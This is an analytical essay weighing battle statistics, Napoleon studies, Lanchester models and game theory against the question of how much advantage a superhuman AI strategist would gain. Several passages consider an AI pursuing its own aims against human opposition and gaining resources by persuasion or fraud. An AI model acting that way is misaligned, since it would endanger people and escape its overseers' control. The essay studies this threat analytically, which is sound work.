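# What the evidence on generals and war outcomes implies about the advantage of a superhuman AI strategist

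## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The Duke of Wellington, who defeated Napoleon at Waterloo in 1815, often said that Napoleon's "presence on the field made the difference of forty thousand men". In *The Emperor on the Battlefield*, Lotzin (2013) set out to test this claim against the record of Napoleonic battles, and other researchers have tried to measure how much difference commanders make in general. Their results now come up in arguments about how much advantage an AI would provide if it were a better strategist than Napoleon.

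A superhuman strategist is an AI whose military planning and decisions are clearly better than those of the best human commanders. People who study battles and wars usually find that numbers, resources and endurance matter a great deal, and that who commands matters less than popular history suggests. The optimist reading of this evidence is that a superhuman strategist could gain only a limited advantage, which would make it less dangerous. The pessimist reading is that the evidence shows no such limit, because every commander studied was human.

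### What Wellington meant

Wellington said that Napoleon's presence on the field made a difference of forty thousand men, but he did not intend the figure as an estimate of Napoleon's genius. Stanhope's *Notes of Conversations with the Duke of Wellington*, a friend's diary of the Duke's talk, records the remark under 2 November 1831. In the entry for 18 September 1836, Wellington calls it "a very loose way of talking" and denies that he had meant anything like a reinforcement of forty thousand.

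"Wellington's Conversations," an 1888 review of the diary in The Spectator, quotes Wellington's explanation at length. He said that Napoleon was both the sovereign of France and the chief of its army. The French state gave soldiers first claim on its offices and rewards, so even a private could dream of ending up with a kingdom, and the troops exerted themselves when the man who gave out the kingdoms was watching. Money and civil administration followed Napoleon to whichever front he took over. His marshals were jealous of one another and often worked at cross purposes until he arrived. In another remark, reproduced by Farnam Street, Wellington said that Napoleon had the "prodigious advantage" of answering to nobody and that no man ever lost more armies, while Wellington had to account for every five hundred men.

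So the most famous number in the subject, Wellington's forty thousand men, mixes skill with political position. Wellington thought Napoleon possibly the greatest commander ever to lead a French army, but he never said how much of the forty thousand came from Napoleon's skill and how much from his being emperor. An AI could have the skill without the political position. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) makes the general point by arguing that if intelligence were just the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, we would have to accept the absurd conclusion that Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

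### The inference in dispute

As a list of premises, the optimist reading runs like this:

1. In the battles and wars on record, differences between commanders explain only a small share of the differences in outcomes.
2. A superhuman strategist is a better commander.
3. So the advantage of having a superhuman strategist would be small.

The conclusion depends on an unstated premise, which is roughly that the gap between the machine and the best human would matter about as little as the gaps between human commanders have. Most of the disagreement is about this premise. Pessimists reject it because they think human generals are so similar that we should expect their differences to have little effect, and that this small effect is no evidence about what a much larger difference would do.

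Optimists defend the step, and their better arguments don't rely on statistics alone. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues from the nature of war that opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a good part of the time. The German plan against France in 1940 worked, but if the Allied generals had understood it sooner and sent forces to meet it, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. Weisiger argues that an AI might have identified that plan as the best option available, but it would still have been a gamble.

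The two stated premises are also open to challenge. The size of the commander's share depends on what one counts, and people on both sides can accept that it is small without agreeing on a figure. The other premise is that a superhuman strategist is "a better commander". A pessimist can say that this understates what the machine could do, since it might run the supply columns and advise every platoon as well as command. An optimist can reply that a commander has authority and subordinates who obey, which the machine may lack. Wellington's account of Napoleon is largely about how much those advantages matter.

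If the unstated premise is false, the argument no longer supports the conclusion that the advantage would be small. That conclusion could still be true for other reasons, such as those Weisiger gives, so a pessimist who wants to show that the advantage would be large also needs an argument.

### Battles, campaigns and wars

"Outcome" can mean the result of an afternoon's fighting or of a decade-long war. The U.S. Army's operations manual, *FM 3-0* (2022), has definitions that are adequate for separating these scales. An engagement is a fight between smaller units, usually over in minutes or hours. A battle is a set of related engagements with larger forces, and may last from days to months. Battles belong to the tactical level of warfare. Campaigns, which combine battles and movements to reach a larger objective, belong to the operational level. Above them is the strategic level, where governments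 decide what they are fighting for and what resources they will commit. *FM 3-0* acknowledges that the levels have no fixed boundaries. It also says that each level requires its own skills, so an AI could be superhuman at fighting battles but no better than an ordinary strategist at deciding which wars to fight.

Winning battles does not always win the war. Nolan (2019) argues in *Do Generals Matter?* that superior generals sometimes win a battle or a campaign but do not deliver victory in long wars between major powers. Attrition decides most of those wars, as one side wears down the other's troops, equipment and will. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae and Napoleon crushed the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz, but both lost their wars. *What Is Strategy in War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) gives Vietnam as an example, where American forces often won on the battlefield but the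 United States had no political strategy that could turn those successes into victory. Napoleon's 1814 campaign, in which he beat three different armies with the same troops, raised Wellington's opinion of his genius more than any other, but it ended with Napoleon's abdication.

These examples were selected, and people tend to remember a spectacular victory followed by ruin. They cannot show how often great generals lose their wars, or how much worse a mediocre general would have done in the same position. They are also hard to read as evidence that skill does not matter. Wellington thought Napoleon lost in 1814 because he "wanted patience" and did not see that he had to fight defensively, which is a criticism of his judgment. Nolan, too, praises the leaders who refused battle, sat behind their fortifications and let the aggressor exhaust himself, and calls them wiser. If refusing battle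 wins wars, someone must have the sense to refuse it, and a superhuman strategist presumably would. Nolan's case against the brilliant battlefield general is therefore a weaker case against the value of good strategic decisions.

So we cannot apply a measurement from battles to wars without further argument. A small edge in each battle might add up over a campaign of twenty, or it might make no difference to the war if the enemy replaces losses faster than he suffers them.

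### Whose skill is it?

Generalship is the skill of a senior commander in planning and directing battles and campaigns. It is easy to confuse with the quality of the troops, meaning their training, experience and willingness to fight. Much of the army that Napoleon led to Austerlitz had spent the previous two years drilling in camps on the Channel coast, and a historian who gives all the credit for the victory to his plan is crediting him with the drill sergeants' work. (He had ordered the drilling, which does not make the accounting easier.)

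Force employment is the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its troops and weapons. Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that counting only soldiers and equipment risks serious error, because armies that use the same equipment differently can get opposite results. He holds that force employment has become more important since 1900, as weapons have become deadlier and survival has come to depend on how troops move and take cover. In a review, Kugler (2005) read Biddle as giving force employment as big a role as the size of the armies and the sophistication of their technology.

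Most of the skill in force employment belongs to people other than the general. A lieutenant takes years to learn how to get a platoon across a field under fire, and a brilliant commander who arrives the week before the battle cannot teach it to several thousand lieutenants. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) recounts how Biddle sorted the existing theories of victory under greater numbers, better technology and force employment, with no separate heading for the individual commander.

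Skill could matter enormously in war even if a researcher finds that swapping one general for another changes little. The skill might belong to the army as a whole, in which case researchers would count it under "quality of the force". Whether an AI could supply that kind of skill is a separate question from whether it could outthink a general like Napoleon.

### Explaining little and mattering little

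The first premise is about the share of variance explained, which is the fraction of the variation in outcomes within a sample that is associated with variation in one factor. The conclusion is about effect size, which is easy to confuse with variance explained but measures how much the outcome changes when the factor changes by a stated amount.

In an imaginary basketball league, every player is between 198 and 202 centimetres tall, and each extra centimetre of height adds half a point a game. Some players score five points a game and others thirty, because they differ in things like practice, quickness and the teammates who pass to them. Height makes a difference of only two points between the shortest player and the tallest, which is hard to notice when scores differ by as much as twenty-five. A statistician who studied this league would correctly report that height explains around one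 per cent of the differences in scoring.

Now a player 230 centimetres tall joins the league. At half a point per centimetre, he should score fifteen points a game more than an otherwise similar player of average height, which would put him near the top of the league on height alone. This could not be seen from the one per cent figure, because that figure depended on how much the players in the sample differed in height. If the league had always taken players of very different heights, the share would have been far larger, even with each centimetre still worth half a point. Statisticians use the term "range restriction" for this weakening of a relation when the sample covers only a narrow range.

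The half point per centimetre is the more useful number, but it comes from players within two centimetres of average height, and nobody has observed whether it holds at thirty centimetres above average. The newcomer might do better than projected, since he can drop the ball into the basket without jumping. He might also do worse, if he cannot keep up with the game or three defenders surround him whenever he is near the ball.

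Pessimists think human generals are like the players in this league. Optimists can accept the point about the one per cent but argue that war has an equivalent of the three defenders.

### What depends on the answer

Two worries about AI depend on how far skill can substitute for resources. The first is that an AI might pursue its own aims against human opposition. It would start with no army, territory or factories except what it could take or persuade people to give it, so it would have to beat opponents who had more of nearly everything. The second is that a state or smaller group might use a superhuman strategist against richer or better-armed rivals.

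If the optimist reading is right, the side with more troops, industry and staying power should usually still win, and governments can judge the danger in roughly the way they do now. Weisiger concludes that countries would then have less reason to race in secret for artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and little reason to attack a rival who seemed about to get it first. A modest edge in strategy could still decide a contest between equals, and the battle statistics don't measure what an AI might gain by fraud or persuasion before fighting began.

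If the pessimist reading is right, the number of soldiers and factories a country has would be a poor guide to its safety, and being first to build a superhuman AI strategist might matter a great deal. Zweibelson (2026) sees the stakes as similarly high, arguing in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that the West needs a new philosophy of war both to win the race for artificial general intelligence and to survive winning it.

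Which reading is closer to the truth may depend on how superhuman the strategist is. The word could describe an AI slightly better than Napoleon or one as far above Napoleon as he was above a first-year cadet. The optimist's inference is strongest for the slightly better AI, because the history of great commanders is a fair guide to a strategist only a little beyond them. That history is much less help in judging a vastly better AI, so an optimist has to rely on claims about war itself, such as Weisiger's claim that a perfect intelligence would often lose. Both readings could therefore be right, each about a different kind of AI. A state that already matches its rivals might get what it wants from the slightly better strategist. An AI that began with no army would need to be vastly better, and would also need some way to get people or machines to carry out its plans.

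## How much commanders have been found to change the results of battles

The optimist's first premise is that differences between commanders explain little of who wins. Researchers have analyzed old battles statistically since at least the 1960s, and several have estimated the effect of leadership, or of Napoleon personally. Their estimates are larger than the premise implies, but they are also hard to trust, for reasons that vary from study to study.

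### Leadership as historians score it

*On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) uses troops, leadership, morale, surprise and other factors to estimate the probability that the attacker would win in battles fought between 1600 and 1973. Its data came from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO), the research group of the American soldier and historian Trevor Dupuy. HERO's historians studied each battle and judged which side had the advantage in factors that can't be counted, such as leadership and morale.

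Rotte and Schmidt fitted a probit model, which takes a weighted sum of the factors and uses a bell curve to turn it into a probability. They then calculated how much the attacker's chance of winning changes when each factor goes up by one, with the force ratio (here the attacker's troops divided by the defender's) at its average of about 2.2.

| Factor | Change in the attacker's chance of winning, in percentage points |
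|---|---|
| Leadership | +45 |
| Morale | +27 |
| Intelligence | +26 |
| Logistics | +20 |
| Surprise | +14 |
| Force ratio | +5 |
| Posture | −2 |
| Training | −2 |
| Technology | −6 |

The last three are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In their summary, Rotte and Schmidt stress that numerical superiority has kept its crucial role, contrary to the fashion for explaining everything by technology. But a one-point increase in the leadership score changes the result almost nine times as much as a one-point increase in the force ratio. The two increases aren't equivalent, because the force ratio can climb from 2 to 3 to 10, while the leadership score soon reaches its limit.

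The leadership figure looks strange when roughly converted into soldiers. One extra point of force ratio means one extra army the size of the defender's, so if the defender has 20,000 men, eight or nine extra points come to about 175,000 men. That is more than four times what Wellington said Napoleon was worth. The real curve is not a straight line, so the 175,000 is not a literal estimate. But it is the supposed value of merely having the better leadership, in battles where few commanders were as good as Napoleon.

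The most likely explanation is hindsight, because HERO's historians knew how each battle had ended when they scored it. They could have judged a general who split his army to be bold if he won and reckless if he lost, even if chance decided the result, such as a courier getting lost. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, political scientists who used the same data in 1998, argued that the bias can't be severe. If the historians had inferred their scores from the results, nearly every factor would be strongly related to victory, and only a few are.

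That defence works better for the data as a whole than for leadership. A historian can look up which side had the better guns without thinking about who won, and technology shows no effect. Scores for leadership and morale depend almost entirely on judgment, and these two factors have the largest effects in the table, which suggests that hindsight influenced the scores. Training is some evidence against this, since scoring it also takes some judgment and it shows no effect. Hindsight therefore probably doesn't account for all 45 points, but there is no way to tell how many it does.

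Dupuy's own ratings of generals have the same problem. He gave leadership scores to Robert E. Lee and to two of the Union generals who fought him, George McClellan and Joseph Hooker. Lee beat Hooker at Chancellorsville in 1863 with roughly half as many men, so anyone who has read about the battle will rate Lee well above Hooker, and that rating will then seem to explain why Lee won. Lotzin describes Dupuy's method as starting from the history and fitting curves by hand, with dozens of variables to adjust, until the curves could predict how a battle went. If such a model predicts from troop numbers that Hooker should win, giving Lee a high score is one way to make it match the result.

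A better test would score the generals before the battle. An analyst might have given Lee a poor mark in early 1862, when Southern newspapers were calling him "Granny Lee" after a disappointing campaign in western Virginia. The Dupuy Institute explains that Dupuy derived his relationships from historical combat to model future combat, so in practice the analyst has to score commanders who haven't won or lost yet. *Frontline Leadership* avoided using evidence from the battle by measuring Union captains only in the weeks when their companies were not in combat.

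### Wins above an average general

In *Napoleon Was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves It*, Ethan Arsht (2017) rated generals without using expert scores. He collected data on 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia and adapted a baseball statistic called wins above replacement, which estimates how many more games a team wins with a player than it would with an ordinary substitute. Arsht's model uses troop numbers to estimate the probability that an average general would have won each battle. The real general's score for that battle is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus that probability.

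At the battle of Borodino in September 1812, for example, Napoleon had slightly more men than Kutuzov, the Russian commander, and the model gives an average general in Napoleon's place a 51 per cent chance of winning. Napoleon won, so he is credited with 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 of a win. Kutuzov had a 49 per cent chance and lost, so he gets 0 − 0.49 = −0.49. Over his 43 battles in Arsht's data, Napoleon totals almost 17 wins above an average general, far more than anyone else, with Julius Caesar a distant second.

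Seventeen extra wins over 43 battles is about 0.39 a battle. So in battles that an average general would have won half the time, Napoleon won close to nine in ten. This is a very large effect, though we can't convert it into a number of soldiers without knowing how much extra soldiers change the odds. The forty thousand men Wellington said Napoleon was worth would have had about the same effect if they had turned an even battle into a near certainty.

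The method credits the general with everything that troop numbers don't explain, so better training, dry weather or the late arrival of the enemy's allies all count as generalship. It also gives Napoleon 0.49 of a win for Borodino, a victory that did him little good. Hickman (2023), in *Butcher's Bills*, puts his army at 600,000 for the invasion of Russia and at only 95,000 by the time he occupied Moscow, and the Russians had not lost the war. Wikipedia is also an odd sample of battles, since volunteers write up the ones that interest them.

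Some of the ranking must also be luck. *Theory of aces* recounts that Enrico Fermi once asked Leslie Groves, the general in charge of building the atomic bomb, what made a general great. Groves said it was winning five battles in a row. Fermi replied that if every battle were a coin toss, one general in 32 would do that by chance. A list of 6,619 generals could include many such streaks. Luck can't explain Napoleon, who won nearly nine in ten of his 43 battles, but most generals fought only a handful, so their scores could easily be noise.

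Simkin and Roychowdhury found much the same thing among the fighter pilots of the First World War. Using the pilots' credited victories and casualty reports, they estimated that skill varied rather little. Manfred von Richthofen, the Red Baron, had the highest score, but they concluded that his skill most likely put him only in the top quarter of active German fighter pilots. Shooting down aircraft is very different from commanding an army, but the case shows that someone can get far better results than his rivals with only somewhat more ability. This may also be true of generals ranked by their results.

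### Pricing Napoleon in soldiers

Two researchers have compared French armies with and without Napoleon. This comparison does not require grading commanders, since a historian can check whether Napoleon was there.

Lotzin used contest success functions, formulas from economics that turn the two sides' resources and skill into each side's probability of winning. They come in two main forms. If A and B are the strengths of the two armies, the ratio form gives side A a probability of Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ), where m sets how much strength matters. An army of 60,000 facing 40,000 then has the same chance of winning as an army of 6,000 facing 4,000. The difference form gives side A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − B))), where k sets how much the gap in strength matters. Under this form the army of 60,000 is more likely to win than the army of 6,000, because it outnumbers its enemy by 20,000 rather than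 2,000.

Wellington's figure of forty thousand men fits the difference form, in which a commander could be worth that many men to an army of any size. If the ratio form is right, a great commander multiplies the strength of the army he has, so he is worth forty thousand men only to an army of a certain size.

Lotzin analysed 158 major battles from Digby Smith's chronological record of the wars of 1792 to 1815. As Hickman quotes the result, Napoleon's presence "effectively doubled the French odds for every 17,000 French soldiers present". Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning. By this estimate, his presence multiplied the odds by four with 34,000 French soldiers, by about five with 40,000, and by sixteen with 68,000, roughly the size of his army at Austerlitz. In an otherwise even battle, his presence would raise the French chance of winning to 83 per cent with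 40,000 soldiers and 94 per cent with 68,000.

In this result, Napoleon's value grows with the size of his army, so he isn't worth a fixed number of men. To work out how many men he was worth to a particular army, we also need to know how much ordinary reinforcements would have improved its odds. Suppose that every 17,000 extra soldiers would have doubled the odds on their own. Then Napoleon was worth as many men as he had with him, and Wellington's figure of forty thousand was right whenever Napoleon had that many. If reinforcements did less than that, he was worth more. This arithmetic rests on an assumption, but it suggests that forty thousand is a reasonable rough figure for the battles Wellington had in mind.

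Hickman used nearly all of the same record, including raids and skirmishes. He excluded engagements for which Smith listed only battalions and squadrons without a headcount, which left 945 engagements on land. He coded each one as a French victory, a draw or a French defeat and fitted an ordered logit, a model for outcomes that have a natural order. Its six inputs were the force ratio, whether Napoleon was in command, whether the fight came before or after 1805, whether it was in Spain or Portugal, whether it was in Russia, and how many national armies took part.

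Napoleon's coefficient was 1.61. A logit coefficient is added to the logarithm of the odds, so his command multiplied the French odds of winning by e^1.61, or about five. Given the standard error, the data are consistent with a multiplier anywhere from just under three to a little over nine. The force ratio had a coefficient of 0.26, so each one-point increase in the ratio multiplied the odds by only 1.3.

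Hickman does not convert Napoleon's effect into troops, but dividing Napoleon's coefficient by the force-ratio coefficient gives about 6.3 points of force ratio. That is equivalent to 125,000 men against an enemy of 20,000, or to Wellington's figure of 40,000 against an enemy of 6,400. The larger figure is surely too high. When a French column of 3,000 meets 300 men, another 3,000 make no difference to who wins. A sample full of such encounters will understate the effect of extra troops in general, and so overstate how many troops Napoleon was worth.

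Hickman defines the force ratio as enemy troops divided by French troops in his methods, but as French troops divided by enemy troops in his results. Only the second definition fits his finding that larger French numbers were associated with victory. His summary of the 945 engagements also gives an average force ratio of 0.007 for drawn battles, which must be a mistake, because it would mean that the French fought to a draw while outnumbered by more than a hundred to one. These problems don't directly affect the coefficient on Napoleon, but they are a reason to rely on "about five" rather than the decimals.

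A bigger problem is Wellington's own point that Napoleon was emperor as well as general. He also brought the Imperial Guard and usually went where the main army was. Both studies compare Napoleon, with all these advantages, to every other French commander, from Marshal Davout down to obscure colonels. Hickman explains that the others were too numerous, and their roles too limited, to code individually. The fivefold increase in odds is therefore the effect of Napoleon's presence, and his skill accounts for an unknown part of it.

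### Numbers predict badly too

Even if commanders explain little of the variation in battle results, the evidence that larger armies explain the rest is also poor.

In 1962 D. Willard of the Research Analysis Corporation, a US Army contractor, studied 1,088 battles fought between 1618 and 1905. He concluded, in Hickman's summary, that the force ratio did not explain who won. *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) examined sixty engagements from the Italian campaigns of 1943 and 1944, most of them two or three days long, that HERO had documented closely. Fain counted how often the smaller force had won and found that force ratios did not predict success well in either her data or Willard's. She added that HERO and Willard may have defined success rather differently, so the agreement between the two sets may not mean much.

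Willard and Fain were mainly testing the Lanchester equations, which date from the First World War and make each side's losses depend on the size of the other side. The best-known version applies to soldiers who can see and pick their targets. In it, an army's fighting power grows with the square of its numbers, so twice the men have four times the power. Willard rearranged the equations so that a single number, g, would show which version held. It should have been 0 for the square law, 1 for a simpler law that covers firing blindly into an area, and in between for a mixture. Willard got values between −0.27 and −0.87, and Fain got −0.59. Willard observed that theorists should be disconcerted, because a negative g seems to mean that troops become deadlier as they suffer casualties.

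Fain's correlations are more useful here than the exponents, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variance explained. The correlation between relative numbers and relative casualties was −0.26, so numbers explained about 7 per cent of the variation in casualties. Fain then replaced the raw numbers with HERO's "combat potentials", which include weapons, terrain, weather and posture and, where the records were good enough, training, morale and the quality of leadership. The correlation strengthened to 0.30, or about 9 per cent of the variation. These are shares of the variation in casualties, not in victories. Even so, the people who knew most about these sixty fights combined every factor they could think of into one figure, and it left more than nine-tenths of the variation unexplained.

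Hickman reports a similar result from Sean Clark, who examined 618 major battles from all of recorded history, divided into eight epochs, and found that the twentieth century was the only one in which having more troops was decisive in most battles. The military folk rule that an attacker needs three men for each defender is also unsettled. The Dupuy Institute has compared versions of it, and depending on the version, an attacker with three times as many men should lose three times as many as the defender, the same number, or a third as many.

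Hickman did find that numbers helped, perhaps because his sample included skirmishes. The French had on average 4.2 times the enemy's numbers in the engagements they won and 1.3 times in those they lost. Lopsided fights are common among skirmishes, where one side may run into a larger force by accident. They are rarer among great battles, because a badly outnumbered general will march away if he can. He usually stays to fight only when he has something to make up for his numbers, such as a strong hill, better troops or confidence in his own ability. Studies of famous battles therefore make numbers look less important than they are. This gives the optimist some support, but it doesn't show how large the bias is.

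### The missing share

None of these studies estimates how much of the variance in battle results commanders explain. Rotte and Schmidt estimate a coefficient for leadership, Arsht ranks commanders, and Lotzin and Hickman estimate one commander's effect on the odds of victory. Studies of commanders' traits wouldn't supply the figure either, because they measure only the part of generalship that the chosen traits capture. Arnold, Chatagnier and Hollibaugh, for example, related traits to results in more than 250 battles of the American Civil War.

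The closest figure to a commander's share of battle outcomes is Hickman's pseudo R-squared, which he reads as showing that his model explains about 6 per cent of the variation. Strictly, a pseudo R-squared measures how much better the model fits than one with no inputs, and it only resembles a share of variance. The figure is for all six inputs together, including Napoleon and the force ratio. The other 94 per cent includes whatever Wellington, Blücher and Archduke Charles contributed, as well as luck and weather, because Napoleon is the only commander Hickman coded.

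A small share of the variance would also be compatible with Napoleon's large effect, because he was absent from most of the engagements. If he had commanded in 60 of the 945 and multiplied the French odds of winning by five, their rate of victory in those 60 would have risen from 46 per cent to 81. His presence would then explain about 3 per cent of the variance in who won across all 945.

*Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Sparse Historical Data* (2025) simulates Rome's wars with Carthage using different weights for commanders and resources. It gives Carthage a 42 per cent chance of winning when the two count equally, and 70 per cent when the commander counts for four-fifths. But the weights are assumptions, so they can't be evidence of how much Hannibal mattered. The results are also peculiar, because Carthage's chance rises to 57 per cent when resources count for four-fifths.

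No agreed figure supports the claim that generals make a modest difference. For a single battle with an exceptional commander, "modest" seems to understate the effect, though no one has yet separated Napoleon's effect as a general from his effect as emperor. The claim better describes the whole record, because exceptional commanders were rare and a model that includes both Napoleon and the force ratio still leaves most results unexplained. Its other support comes from histories of entire wars, such as Nolan's history of attrition.

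## The view that the evidence limits the advantage

Histories of whole wars support the optimist reading better than the battle statistics do, because they include what happens after a brilliant victory. In Nolan's account, the losers of a great battle often raise new armies, find allies and keep fighting until the victor runs short of men or money.

### Losing battles and winning wars

After its defeat at Cannae in 216 BC, Rome refused to negotiate. It bought and armed slaves, had more than twenty legions in the field within a few years, and mostly avoided open battle with Hannibal while it retook the cities that had defected to him. Hannibal stayed in Italy for another thirteen years without winning the war.

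Austria made peace within a month of losing at Austerlitz in December 1805, but it fought Napoleon again in 1809 and in 1813, the last time alongside Russia and Prussia. To counter his talent, the allies agreed in 1813 to retreat from any army he led in person and to attack those led by his marshals. The Soviet Union lost some 600,000 soldiers when Germany encircled its forces at Kiev in September 1941, but it called up millions more, moved factories eastward, and took Berlin less than four years later.

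Nolan attributes these outcomes to strategic depth, meaning the territory, people, industry and allies a country can draw on after a defeat, together with the will to keep using them. He doubts that there are geniuses in modern war, and adds that "war is too complex even for a genius to control". A superhuman strategist in Hannibal's place might have won Cannae with fewer casualties, but Rome would still have had the men for another army.

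The argument is strongest for a strategist on the weaker side. In an interview for Boston University's *The Allure of Battle*, Nolan says that a quick, decisive battle appeals to small nations because it gives them hope of beating larger ones. He thinks this hope is nearly always misguided, because modern wars involve whole societies, and a society that has already lost lives and money keeps fighting after its army loses a battle.

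Recent wars fit this pattern. In a Foreign Affairs essay, excerpted by the blog rosecoveredglasses (2026) in *The Myth of Military Victory In Modern Wars Today*, Stephen Biddle, Sam Winter-Levy and Yuri Zhukov list governments that expected a short, violent campaign to settle a conflict: Russia in Ukraine in 2022, Israel in Gaza in 2023, and the United States in Iran in February 2026. They argue that force can never entirely remove an enemy's ability to choose what to do next. Russia responded to its failure to win quickly by building a much larger army, and Whisler and Kofman (2026) examine that expansion in *A Return to Mass*.

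Nolan says that the countries that endured won "far more often" than the aggressors who gambled on a short war, but his essay gives no count, and his evidence has a selection problem. Mandel (2018), in *Book Review*, quotes the description of the subject of Nolan's book as "the biggest wars among the major powers". A war that one side wins in seven weeks seldom becomes one of the biggest, so this selection leaves out many of the cases in which a quick victory worked.

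Prussia did beat Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and four years later it trapped the French field armies within two months. Frank Hoffman, reviewing Cathal J. Nolan's *The Allure of Battle* for the Modern War Institute, attributes the victory over Austria to railways, fast mobilization and a better infantry rifle as well as planning, and notes that Paris held out until January 1871. These exceptions show that short wars between great powers happen, but they are weaker evidence that a brilliant general can produce one without a good army and a railway network.

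The famous commanders are also a skewed sample. Generals get more credit for winning while outnumbered than for winning with three times the enemy's men. If people remember generals for beating the odds, many of those remembered as great will have served the weaker side, which usually loses in the end. Brilliance would then be associated with losing wars even if it always helped. The winners had talented generals too, such as Scipio, who beat Hannibal at Zama in 202 BC.

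Whether a general won a war also depends on where one war ends and the next begins. Napoleon lost if 1803 to 1815 counts as one war, but if each coalition against him counts separately, he won the war of 1805 in about three months and several more after it. He dominated most of Europe for most of a decade, and a superhuman strategist that could do only that would still be dangerous.

### Opponents who refuse to be predictable

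Nolan accepts that the genius wins his battles, but Weisiger does not, because he assumes that opponents have learned to be unpredictable. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among his options at random, with set probabilities, so that the opponent has no pattern to find.

The simplest example is matching pennies. Two players each hide a coin and reveal them together. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the player who wants a match is a superhuman intelligence and shows heads with probability p, while her opponent tosses a fair coin. She matches his heads with probability p × ½ and his tails with probability (1 − p) × ½, so her chance of winning is ½ whatever p is. Since she can only choose p, she can't beat a fair coin on average, however intelligent she is.

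A general's options are seldom equally valuable, so he can't just toss a coin. Say a defender has one reserve and two mountain passes to guard. An attack that meets the reserve gains nothing. An unopposed attack gains 3 points through the northern pass, which leads to the capital, and 1 through the southern. If the defender tosses a coin, the attacker does best by always going north, which gains 1.5 points on average. If the defender guards the north three times in four, the attacker averages 0.75 points whether he goes north (3 × ¼) or south (1 × ¾), so he again can't gain by trying to outguess the defender. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player has a mix with this kind of guarantee in every two-player game with finitely many options where one side gains what the other loses.

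But how much the guarantee protects the defender depends on his position. Here he loses 0.75 on average even with perfect play, and he would lose less if he had a second reserve. Unpredictable play removes the stronger mind's advantage in guessing, so the result depends on the material balance, as it must for the optimist reading to hold.

Real opponents do not randomize perfectly. Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, had people play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a very simple program that predicted each move from the previous two rounds. Random play would have broken even. The 298 people who stayed engaged finished about 15 rounds behind on average, which is like winning 46 per cent of the rounds that weren't ties. Results varied widely between players, and a player who abruptly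 changed his habits regained ground because the program had learned his old ones.

So even a crude program can exploit human habits, though the advantage is modest. People can also be less predictable than this. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, players facing an opponent they could not exploit played roughly at random as a group, at least on the biases that the experimenters measured. Professional footballers mix their penalty kicks nearly as theory recommends, while tennis players switch the direction of their serves too often. A superhuman strategist would surely find subtler patterns, but it would have far less to learn from than 300 rounds, since a general makes only a few major decisions in a war. The general could also choose at random, for example by rolling dice.

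Matching pennies makes two other assumptions that seem more fragile than the assumption that the players randomize. The first is that each side's plan stays hidden. An army preparing an offensive has to move fuel, shells and bridging equipment where somebody may see them, and a strategist that inferred the plan from this traffic wouldn't need to guess. The second is that the players know every option, because a defender who randomizes perfectly between guarding two passes has no protection against an enemy who finds a third.

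The German attack on France in 1940, Weisiger's example of a gamble, has something of both. The Allies sent their best mobile forces into the Low Countries and thought the wooded Ardennes a poor route for tanks. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) recounts that when Churchill visited French headquarters after the breakthrough and asked where the strategic reserve was, he was told there was none. The French had committed everything to one route. Nobody could have been sure of this beforehand, so the attack was still a gamble. A pessimist can answer that the odds were good because the opponent had made a mistake, and that a superhuman strategist would be better at finding such mistakes and so would come out ahead despite losing some of its gambles.

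### Defences, speed and supply

In some positions, a commander has no gamble worth taking. Weisiger argues that modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place, so competent armies spread out, hide, combine different weapons and give up ground to gain time. Breaking through them is extremely hard, and "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". An AI that could simulate the battlefield accurately might find the way through that would lose the fewest men and vehicles, but those losses could still be more than the attacker has.

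An AI would also be faster than any human staff. It might direct swarms of drones that overwhelm local defenders before they can react. Weisiger accepts that this could make attacks succeed where they now fail, but also considers how the enemy would respond. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and plain netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, and it won't survive long against a well-armed enemy. The army with the AI therefore needs a constant supply of new drones and can attack only as fast as factories replace them.

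The remaining limits Weisiger describes come from outside the battlefield. Nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, and even one getting through could be intolerable, so no sensible government would risk its cities on an AI's plan for a disarming strike. Winning battles also doesn't settle who governs afterwards. The United States defeated the armies and governments of Iraq and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted. He expects AI-written propaganda to make this harder, since people who suspect that a message comes from the enemy's AI may resist more stubbornly.

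He does not think that the gains would be trivial. An army unprepared for modern battle would fall even further behind one that used AI well. He considers cyberattack the most plausible area for a large advantage, although he points out that there is no reliable way for an AI to reach a computer with no outside connection. ("Reliable" matters here. The Stuxnet worm reached isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a memory stick that somebody carried in.)

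Most of these limits apply to an attacker trying to conquer a competent enemy. A superhuman strategist on the defensive would benefit from them, and Weisiger expects AI to make well-supplied defences even stronger. Deterrence also depends on having something to lose. An AI acting for itself may not care about losing cities, as a state with an AI adviser would, but it would still need computers and electricity.

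### What numbers demand

Prepared defences make attacks costly, and the Lanchester equations give a way to calculate how costly it is to be outnumbered. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green soldiers, and let r and g be their effectiveness, meaning the number of enemies each soldier puts out of action per hour. When everyone can see and aim at a target, red loses gG soldiers an hour and green loses rR:

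dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts out positive, green cannot have soldiers left when red has none, so red wins. The two sides are equal when rR² = gG². Under this rule, called the square law, if green has twice as many soldiers, each red soldier must be four times as effective to make the sides equal, because G² is four times R².

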